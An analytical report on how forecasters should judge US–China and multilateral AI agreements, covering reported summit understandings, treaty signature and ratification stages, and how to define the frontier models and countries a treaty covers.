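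China's account does not include this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is one leader's general statement and does not mention military decisions. The only new agreement in the Chinese account is to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

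Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), includes a remark by Trump that the two countries should cooperate more on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua's English version omits this remark. Neither version reports an agreement on military AI.

China's silence is weak evidence that no agreement exists, since the White House left the AI dialogue out of its May fact sheet and then confirmed it four months later. However, China did publish the understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, which suggests that it doesn't object in principle to putting such a statement on record. The public evidence supports only that a senior US official says the leaders agreed. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (late November 2026) presented the agreement as a fact, but its headline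 also noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, stating that the leaders had agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither the Chinese accounts nor Bessent's interview mentions such guardrails. A question should not resolve as yes on that report alone.

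It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The Associated Press had described it as a separate dialogue on AI, but the South Korean news agency Yonhap, in The Korea Times, thought the White House probably meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. The leaders met on 19 November, which was enough on Yonhap's reading, but confirming the dialogue on the AP's reading would require evidence of a session between officials.

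### Plans for the December G20 meeting

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters' report on Shenzhen, carried by AsiaOne, links that meeting to tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce but does not mention any planned agreement on AI. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so a broad G20 text on AI safety looks unlikely.

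The action plan is a more plausible place for new AI terms, since the two governments have agreed to write it but have not announced its contents or a date. If they publish it as a joint document with a section on AI, forecasters would no longer have to compare separate accounts. Joint publication would still not make it a treaty, because courts look for an intention to be legally bound.

### Three question wordings

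Polymarket's markets on US–China trade use the phrase "publicly announced mutual agreement". A Manifold market on the US–China dialogue requires a joint statement committing to a shared safety benchmark. A stricter question could require a treaty signed by both countries. This comparison assumes that each wording applied to AI in general and that each event came before the deadline.

| Event | "Publicly announced mutual agreement" | "Joint statement committing to a shared safety benchmark" | "Treaty signed by both" |
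|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Probably yes | Probably no | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Yes if spoken remarks count | No | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No clear answer | No | No |

The first wording does not specify who has to announce the agreement. Bessent's interview could resolve the Shenzhen case to yes if one government's announcement is enough, but on the present evidence the answer is no if both must announce it. The word "mutual" does not resolve this, because it describes the agreement, not the announcement. Polymarket's voters sometimes rely on a consensus of credible reporting, but the Reuters headline attributes the Shenzhen agreement to Bessent, so even if many outlets repeated the story, they would still be relying on his account alone.

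This wording also sets no minimum for what the countries must agree to do. The September summit clearly counts as a yes, even though the two governments agreed only to talk and to set up a channel. That answer is of little use for forecasting limits on AI. The wording works better for trade, where an agreement often includes a tariff rate or a quantity of goods that people can check.

The September announcement does not satisfy the Manifold wording because the two governments' texts contain no safety benchmark. Their statements did come well within the market's 24-hour limit for separate documents. The White House posted its fact sheet at about 03:30 UTC on 26 September, and the Associated Press had reported on both statements less than eight hours later. The texts also probably match closely enough, despite using different names for AI. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed in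 November, would not be enough either, since two countries can compare their tests without committing to the same one.

The Lima understanding is a harder case because "benchmark" is vague. In AI research, a benchmark is normally a set of test problems with a score, and the understanding includes no such test. A generous judge could take the word to mean any shared standard of conduct, including human control of nuclear weapons. A question writer could avoid this ambiguity by requiring a named test or a measurable threshold.

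The treaty wording gives the clearest answers, and they are all no, because there is no known treaty text and no report from either government that anyone signed one. However, this wording treats a written commitment that matches on both sides, like the one from Lima, the same as a claim that only one side has confirmed. Metaculus' questions on a US–China AI treaty have a similar limitation.

### What parallel statements are worth

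There is a good case for taking separate but matching statements seriously. Rivals can make them without a legislative vote or inspections. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty.

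A closer precedent is the understanding that Barack Obama and Xi announced in September 2015, under which neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye later reported that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen. However, the fall had begun around mid-2014, so the understanding was at most part of the cause. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking the understanding.

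A signed text would not guarantee cooperation either. The US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces discuss safety at sea, in 1998. China cancelled talks under it in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the experience of this agreement. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

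The case against relying on parallel statements is that outsiders cannot check their terms. Without a joint text, it may be impossible to tell what each side promised, as with Bessent's different descriptions of the Shenzhen agreement. Even when the promises are clear, compliance can be hard to verify, since no satellite image would show whether a person or a machine had decided to launch a missile. The 1991 withdrawals included no agreed inspections, so the United States could not confirm how many weapons Russia had destroyed, and it later accused Russia of failing to keep some of its promises.

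Both arguments are sound, but how much each one matters depends on the understanding. Under a pledge of human control, each government has to trust the other about decisions it cannot observe. The incident channel is easier to check, because each government would know whether the other had answered a test message, and both could announce the result. A forecaster who wants evidence of cooperation could therefore ask whether both governments will confirm by a given date that the channel is working. That confirmation would be stronger evidence than another announcement that they had agreed to set it up.

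## Signature, ratification and entry into force

The United States and China have no known treaty text on AI, so none of their understandings has begun the process of becoming a binding treaty. Negotiators first adopt a text and open it for signature. Governments sign it and later consent to be bound, and the treaty enters into force once enough of them have consented. Years can pass between these steps, and some treaties never complete them. A headline about states "agreeing" to a treaty could refer to almost any of these steps.

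The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). A conference adopted it on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. Many of its rules are defaults that a treaty's drafters can replace.

### Adoption and opening for signature

Negotiators adopt a treaty when they settle its text. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every state that helped to draw up the text must consent. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not oblige any state to carry out the treaty. Only the clauses that states need to join it, such as those on ratification and the depositary, apply from adoption (Article 24).

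Whether a treaty is adopted can depend on the voting rule. States began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *History of the Treaty*, India blocked the text in 1996, partly because of the treaty's rule on entry into force. Australia then took an identical draft to the UN General Assembly, where India could not block it. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

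Opening for signature is the date from which states may sign. The test-ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, two weeks after its adoption, and Bill Clinton signed it for the United States that day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Two governments making a treaty with each other usually skip this step and sign when the text is ready.

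### What a signature does

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to its terms. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", unless it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party.

If an AI treaty capped the size of training runs and required annual reports, a state that had only signed it would not have to file the reports. One run slightly over the cap would probably not defeat the treaty's purpose, but rushing to finish an enormous run before the cap took effect might.

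A signer can end this duty by announcing that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, in 2000 and made such an announcement to the UN in 2002. The UN's treaty records still list the US signature, with a note about the announcement. A forecast question that depended only on whether the United States had signed would therefore still resolve as yes.

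Under Article 12, a state's signature binds it at once if the treaty provides for this, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed on it, or if the state made that intention clear during the negotiation or in its representative's powers. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea entered into force on the day the two countries signed it. A US–China agreement on AI incidents could work the same way, with both countries becoming parties when they sign. Governments can also bind themselves by exchanging letters or notes, if they have agreed that the exchange will have that effect (Article 13).

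Photographs of a ceremony are poor evidence of what kind of signature officials gave. Officials sometimes only initial a text, which normally confirms its wording and counts as a signature only if the states agreed it would. They can also sign "ad referendum", which becomes a full signature when their government confirms it.

### Ratification and other forms of consent

In domestic politics, "ratification" often means a vote in parliament, but in the Vienna Convention it means the international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound by a treaty. Under Article 16, that consent normally takes effect when states exchange their instruments of ratification, deposit them with the depositary or, if they have agreed to use this method, notify each other or the depositary. Journalists could therefore report that a parliament has "ratified" an AI treaty months before the state consents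 to be bound, and the government might never deposit the instrument.

CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) describes a typical final step in ratification. CTBTO is the organisation preparing for the test-ban treaty's entry into force. Tonga's ambassador delivered the country's instrument of ratification at UN headquarters in New York on 7 July 2026, which is the date a forecaster would use.

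Acceptance, approval and accession have the same effect as ratification. Governments often choose between ratification, acceptance and approval to suit their constitutions. Accession is the route for states that have not signed, and it is available only if the treaty provides for it or the states concerned agree to it (Article 15). A question that refers only to "ratifications" should specify whether the other three count.

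A state can also ratify a treaty without accepting all of it. Unless the treaty forbids reservations, a state can attach one that excludes or changes some provisions for itself, as long as the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The test-ban treaty allows no reservations to its articles. If an AI treaty did allow them, many states could ratify it while each opting out of a different duty.

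The Convention calls a state that has consented to be bound a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force. The state becomes a "party" only when the treaty is in force for it, though journalists and even diplomats often use "party" for both.

### Entry into force and provisional application

A treaty enters into force on the date or under the conditions set out in its text (Article 24). If the text sets none and the negotiating states have not agreed on anything else, all of them must first consent to be bound. Most treaties with many members set a lower threshold, which affects how soon they take effect and which states they bind at that point. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed 50 ratifications from any states, and it entered into force in January 2021 with no nuclear-armed state among its parties. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced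 at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it took effect less than eleven months after its adoption. The Council of Europe's AI convention has one ratification so far and has not met its threshold.

A treaty can be in force generally but not for a particular country. If a state consents after the treaty has entered into force, it takes effect for that state on the date of consent unless its terms set another date. Under the test-ban treaty, the state would wait 30 days. Parties must perform the treaty in good faith (Vienna Convention, Article 26). The treaty does not normally apply to acts that ended before it took effect for the state concerned (Article 28), so a new cap on training would not usually make a training run completed before then a violation.

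States can also apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or they otherwise agree to it (Article 25). For example, Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators found that Russia had been bound to apply the treaty provisionally, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia disputed the ruling. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can stop applying a treaty provisionally by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party.

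Provisional application would suit an AI treaty whose drafters thought ratification would take too long. However, a forecast question about "entry into force" would still resolve as no, even if governments were already following the treaty.

### The test-ban treaty after 30 years

The test-ban treaty has been open for signature since 1996 and is still not in force.

| Stage | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|
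| Adoption | 10 September 1996 |
| Opening for signature | 24 September 1996 |
| Signature | 188 states |
| Ratification | 179 states |
| Entry into force | Not yet |
| Parties, in the Vienna Convention's sense | None |

The counts come from a July 2026 factsheet by CTBTO (2026). That many ratifications would bring almost any other treaty into force, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reprints the list of these states, which took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Of these, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed the treaty either.

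The total of 179 ratifications therefore doesn't show how close the treaty is to taking effect. Only 35 of them are from states on the list, and the other 144, including Tonga's, make no difference to entry into force. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which raised the number of missing states from eight to nine. Papua New Guinea's ratification the next year restored the overall total, but the number of missing states stayed at nine because Papua New Guinea is not on the list.

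Since 1999, states that have ratified have held conferences, usually every two years, to speed up the process. At the September 2025 conference, they regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the listed states that had not joined, according to the declaration in the NPT Briefing Book.

The treaty has still had practical effects. CTBTO has certified 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities, and the network detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. States conducted more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996 and have tested on only ten occasions since, by CTBTO's count. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed, conducted the tests on all ten occasions. This does not prove that signing stopped the others, because the United States ended its explosive tests in 1992, four years before it signed. But a forecaster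 who used entry into force as a proxy for an end to testing would have been badly wrong about the signers.

Because the test ban treaty is not in force, states cannot request an on-site inspection, and a government that resumed testing would not violate the treaty's main ban. Renewed testing became a less remote possibility in late 2025, when the United States and Russia both threatened to resume tests (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny.

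A US test explosion would be hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 18, since the test-ban treaty's purpose is to stop such explosions. But the United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, and it could argue that it has shown it will not join the test-ban treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. States that have ratified the treaty could instead argue that 30 years is too long a delay, because Article 18 protects a treaty between their ratification and its entry into force only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

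### Two Metaculus questions about the same treaty

The two Metaculus questions on a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" cover different stages. One asks whether the United States and China will sign such a treaty before certain years. The other, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), asks whether they will be party to one in those years. The table compares the forecasts at two dates and gives the chance of being party divided by the chance of signature.

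| Date of forecast | Event | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Signed | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| December 2024 | Party | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| December 2024 | Party ÷ signed | 57% | 52% | 53% |
| August 2025 | Signed | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| August 2025 | Party | 16% | 25% | – |
| August 2025 | Party ÷ signed | 62% | 63% | – |

If the same people answered both questions, the deadlines matched, and the two countries could become parties only by signing first, the division would mean that forecasters in December 2024 gave a signed treaty slightly more than a 50% chance of binding both countries. None of these conditions is certain to hold.

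Each question had fewer than 30 forecasters even in August 2025, and small errors in the forecasts can change the ratio a lot. If the two December forecasts for 2030 were each off by five percentage points in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 38% (15 ÷ 40) or as high as 83% (25 ÷ 30).

The deadlines are also worded differently. If both countries signed and joined a treaty in June 2030, they would literally be party to it "in" 2030, but they would not have signed it "before" 2030. However, the cut-off for "in" is probably the start of each year, because Metaculus resolved the 2025 part of the party question as no on 1 January 2025, and the whole question closes on 1 January 2040. Even with the same cut-off, a country that signed and later withdrew would still have signed but would no longer be a party.

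The ratios also combine treaties that the two countries never ratify with treaties that they have not ratified yet. If both countries always became parties exactly three years after signing, their chances of being party by 2030, 2035 and 2040 would equal their chances of having signed by 2027, 2032 and 2037. Those chances would be about 15%, 44% and 63% if the probability of signature rose in a straight line between the December figures. Dividing them by the signature forecasts for 2030, 2035 and 2040 gives 42%, 76% and 90%. A delay alone should therefore make the ratio climb steeply as the deadline gets later, but the actual ratios are nearly flat. Perhaps forecasters expected that many signed treaties would never be ratified, as neither country has yet ratified the test-ban treaty, or perhaps the two small crowds did not coordinate their answers.

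By August 2025, the forecast for signature by 2030 had fallen by about a quarter since December, and the forecast for being party by 2030 had fallen by a fifth. The ratio rose because the signature forecast fell more, so the higher ratios in August are not evidence of greater optimism about ratification. July's party forecast cannot fill the gap for 2040. It was 40%, or 80% of August's signature forecast, but the other two party forecasts fell by three and five points between July and August, so the 2040 forecast had probably fallen too.

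Both sets of August figures were unchanged in October 2025. The newer Metaculus question on limiting frontier development had 144 forecasters and stood at 9% in June 2026. It covers only whether the two countries will "reach an agreement", and its title does not name a stage, so the 9% figure cannot be used to extend either series.

Neither title in the older pair defines "controls or monitors". A treaty under which governments reported large training runs to each other would seem to qualify, even if it set no limits. The titles also allow a treaty with many members, so the two countries would not have to negotiate a bilateral one.

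### A market that needs only one ratification

The Manifold market *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* resolves yes if at least one state deposits its ratification of the draft treaty by the end of 2030, whether or not the treaty is in force. A signature does not count, and the market resolves according to the depositary's records. Ratification includes acceptance, approval and accession, so a government's choice of term alone could not cause a dispute.

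The market allows changes to the draft, but the final treaty must set up a joint laboratory and an international commission, and ban large training runs outside the laboratory's remit. When a trader asked whether a stricter treaty from other authors would qualify, the market's creator said it would need at least those three features.

The definition of ratification includes "other established means" of consent, which could cover a signature that binds at once, but the market also requires a deposited instrument. These two conditions would conflict if a treaty bound its signers immediately. The deposit requirement would also be a problem for a bilateral treaty if the two governments exchanged instruments with each other and had no depositary.

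We would also learn little about AI development from a yes, because a single contracting state would normally have no duty to comply with the ban. The market is a reasonable measure of whether the proposal can gain the support of at least one government. Quoting its probability as the chance of a ban on large training runs would overstate the likelihood of one.

### Which stage to ask about

Signature is the best stage for measuring political will because it happens early, usually in public, and a head of government can often arrange it without waiting for a legislature. Because it often doesn't need the legislature's approval, it is also a weak predictor of ratification. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it in the 30 years since.

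A forecaster who wants to know whether a state has accepted legal obligations should ask about consent to be bound, which covers ratification, accession and binding signature. If a state can withdraw its consent before entry into force, as Russia did, the forecaster should also specify whether a ratification must still stand on the closing date or only have happened before it.

Entry into force is the right stage for a question about legal effect, provided that the question names the states. "In force for both the United States and China" excludes a treaty that binds only other countries. The question also needs a deadline that allows for the delay between ratification and entry into force. Under a 180-day rule like the test-ban treaty's, an AI treaty that received its last required ratification in August 2029 would enter into force in early 2030. A question with a deadline of 31 December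 2029 would therefore resolve as no, even though all the required states had ratified the treaty by then.

A question about when the rules start to apply should cover provisional application as well as entry into force. It could ask whether, on 31 December 2030, the treaty will be in force for both countries or both will be applying its limits provisionally under the treaty's terms. If it asked only about entry into force, a forecaster could correctly predict that the treaty would not be in force and still be surprised to find both governments following it.

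## Which AI systems and which countries an agreement must cover

A forecast question has to specify which AI systems and which countries an agreement must cover. A treaty on AI could be in force for both the United States and China but deal only with weapons or online trade, and so not affect frontier models. A treaty on frontier models could also be in force only among countries where nobody builds them.

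### Three definitions of a frontier model

So far, "frontier model" has meant one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition is too loose for someone deciding in 2035 whether a treaty covers such models. A question writer could define the term more precisely by the amount of computation used to train a model, its measured capabilities, or its rank among current models.

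Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Joe Biden used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no known model had reached it.

A treaty with that threshold would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that these models each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems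 and act as assistants. A reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

A fixed threshold goes out of date because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would then take about 1.2 × 10^24 in 2030 (10^26 ÷ 3^4). A treaty that still used 10^26 would miss an equally capable model unless its developer used 81 times as much compute as necessary. The threshold would also cover some models that are no longer at the frontier. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10^26 operations, so the treaty would cover it but not newer and better Claude models.

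Someone resolving a question may not be able to find out how much compute a model took, because companies seldom publish the number. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a post in which Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said outsiders often overestimate the compute for Anthropic's models.

backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute, since developers might soon train dangerous models on computers that nobody is watching. That may be too pessimistic for now. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can manage in training, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Inspectors could probably find a facility of that size, and governments could lower the threshold. But at 10^24 operations the same run would need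 only about 290 chips, which many universities and small companies could afford.

A treaty could instead cover any model that reaches a certain level of capability. Capability is closer to what most people worry about, but governments would have to agree on how to measure it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning could make a model much better at science or coding without changing its pretraining loss.

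Another option is an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on one such index, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty covered models that scored at least 155, nobody could be sure whether it covered Gemini 3 Pro. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has a scale on which each point represents the same improvement. This is a bigger problem for claims about the speed of progress than for a threshold, which only has to separate higher-scoring models from lower-scoring ones. But Lewis also argues that each measure captures something related to capability rather than capability itself, so a threshold could still put models on the wrong side.

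As models improve, more of them pass a capability threshold, so its coverage changes in the opposite direction from that of a compute threshold. The best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics. A level that only a few models reach in 2026 could be common by 2030. A treaty with a threshold at that level would then cover hundreds of unremarkable models, which would suit someone who thinks all models above the level are dangerous, but not a forecaster who asked about "frontier models".

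Defining frontier models by rank, for example as the five with the highest scores on a named index on the closing date, avoids both kinds of ageing. This would work badly in a treaty, because a dangerous model would no longer be covered once five others scored higher. It works better in a forecast question, which does not have to use the treaty's own definition and can ask whether the treaty places duties on the developers of the five top-ranked models.

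Rank also causes problems in a question that runs for ten years, because the index may no longer exist and companies may keep their best models to themselves. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A ranking of public models would have missed all three. The question writer can reduce these risks by naming a second index and stating whether unreleased models count.

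### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

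From 2024 to 2026, an expert group worked on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Support for a treaty grew during that time. In 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution on these weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states in favour of starting negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript.

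The convention's parties then held a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Negotiators weakened the text in stages on the last night, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. A majority had wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The draft changed this to an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but be presumed to be a protocol, and negotiators later dropped that presumption. At about 2 a.m., the draft still provided for negotiations on an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate"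 and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

These changes would affect how a forecast question resolves. "Will states agree by the end of 2026 to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons?" should resolve as no, because the parties agreed neither to negotiate nor to make a treaty. "Will states agree to work on an instrument on autonomous weapons?" should resolve as yes. If the parties adopt a protocol in 2028, it will enter into force under the convention six months after the twentieth state consents.

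Even a strict protocol would probably not regulate how companies train frontier models. It could restrict an army that used a frontier model to choose targets, but the developer could keep building larger models for other customers.

### An AI article in a trade agreement

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement is a treaty on digital trade that Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. It entered into force for New Zealand and Singapore in January 2021, and South Korea joined in 2024. In its one article on AI, the parties recognise the value of ethical and governance frameworks, and they "shall endeavour" to promote them and to take account of principles such as transparency and fairness.

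"Shall" makes this a legal duty, but only a duty to try. A government could probably satisfy it by publishing a voluntary guide for companies. Still, the article is part of a treaty in force, so it arguably met the literal terms of a question about "binding international rules on AI" almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, even though people who ask when states will reach a binding AI agreement don't mean this kind of article.

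A question writer can exclude such cases by requiring AI to be the treaty's main subject, but that rule would also exclude a broad trade treaty in which the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training. It would be safer to count any treaty with a provision on AI and to specify what the provision must require.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main project for AI governance is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Its founding agreement is a treaty. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed it at a ceremony on 16 July 2026, where Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also calls the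 agreement a treaty.

Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. With the original 29, that makes 37, but by 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. The original 29 may not have included China, or another country may have signed later. The United States has not joined.

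On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement, according to the decision text Xinhua published. The foreign ministry described China as the first country to ratify. China's formal notice of consent, which is what counts in international law, may come later.

The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, according to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), who reviewed its articles. It covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions include helping countries build AI capacity, matching supply with demand, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. One of its four purposes is to address the risks of AI, but none of the provisions Magliveras describes limits what a member may build. Members must pay annual contributions and give at least a year's notice before leaving.

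If two more countries ratify, China will soon be party to a binding multilateral treaty devoted to AI. That would settle the question "Will China join a binding AI treaty before 2028?", but would be almost no evidence about whether China would accept limits on its frontier developers. WAICO could become more important later. Magliveras thinks it might produce legally binding principles without a further treaty. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, published by CEIAS, a European institute for Asian studies, describes China's bid for leadership in AI governance as "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

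| | Autonomous weapons talks | Digital Economy Partnership Agreement | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Not yet | Yes, in force | Yes, needs three ratifications |
| AI systems | Autonomous weapons | AI in the digital economy | Civilian AI |
| United States | Takes part | Not a party | Has not signed |
| China | Takes part | Applied to join in 2021 | Signed, and its legislature voted to ratify |
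| Duty on frontier training | None | None | None |

### Whether a treaty on all AI covers frontier models

WAICO's agreement applies to civilian AI in general, which a lawyer would probably say includes frontier models. The same is true of other broad texts. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for example, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, and every frontier model does this.

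A treaty can cover AI models that its drafters could not have known about. In 2009 the International Court of Justice interpreted the word "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua about a river on their border. Nicaragua argued that the word meant only trade in goods, as it had in 1858. The Court held that when states use a general term in a treaty with no end date, they normally expect its meaning to change over time, so "commerce" now included carrying tourists. By the same reasoning, "artificial intelligence" in a 2026 treaty would include a model from 2035.

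A model can fall within a treaty's definition of AI even if the treaty doesn't affect how anyone builds it. Suppose a treaty requires governments to tell citizens when an AI system has helped decide their benefits. The treaty applies to a welfare office that uses a frontier model for this purpose, but it places no new duties on the company that trained the model. That company could train a model a hundred times larger without violating the treaty.

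Whether a treaty counts should depend on whether at least one of its duties applies to the training or release of the models that the question defines as frontier, rather than on whether it mentions frontier models by name. A treaty under which nobody could train any AI system without an international licence would be extremely strict on frontier developers, even if it never used the word "frontier". Requiring the name would exclude that treaty, but would include one that mentioned frontier models only to express concern about them.

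### Two countries, a region or the whole world

The choice of countries affects how easily governments can reach an agreement and how much it can achieve. Two states can negotiate in private, and neither can be outvoted. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, but companies elsewhere could continue their work, and developers might move to other countries to avoid the rules.

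A regional agreement can draw on existing institutions and shared laws, and it can also involve outsiders. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, and five nuclear-armed states promised in a separate protocol not to use them against its parties. A regional AI treaty could similarly keep foreign companies from training large models in the region's data centres, but it would not stop them from doing so at home.

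A near-universal agreement leaves developers few countries to move to if they want to avoid its rules. Every UN member state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the more countries negotiate, the more likely one is to object, and objections can greatly weaken a text when every participant has a veto, as in the weapons talks. States that favour strict rules could make a treaty without the objectors, as Løvold suggests they now should, but it would probably exclude the countries whose weapons worry them most.

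The European Union complicates any count of countries because it can join a treaty as a single party if the treaty allows this. Under EU law, a treaty the Union concludes also binds its 27 member states, but under international law they are not parties unless they join separately. So when the Union alone ratifies a treaty, a forecaster could count one party or 27 countries. The Union and all its members joined the Paris climate agreement, which had a clause preventing the Union's ratification from counting in addition to theirs towards entry into force.

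The subject of a treaty affects who can join. The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, limits its members' freedom to make treaties that would affect the Act's rules. France and Germany might therefore never ratify a treaty on commercial AI themselves, even if the Union did. They would be more likely to join a treaty on autonomous weapons individually, because the AI Act does not cover military uses. According to Magliveras, WAICO is open to "all states", which suggests that the Union could not join unless the agreement were changed.

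### Why the number of parties is a poor measure

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bars its more than 70 parties from developing, possessing or threatening to use nuclear weapons, but none of the nine states that hold the world's roughly 12,000 warheads has joined. New START had only two parties, the United States and Russia, which hold almost nine-tenths of those warheads. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026.

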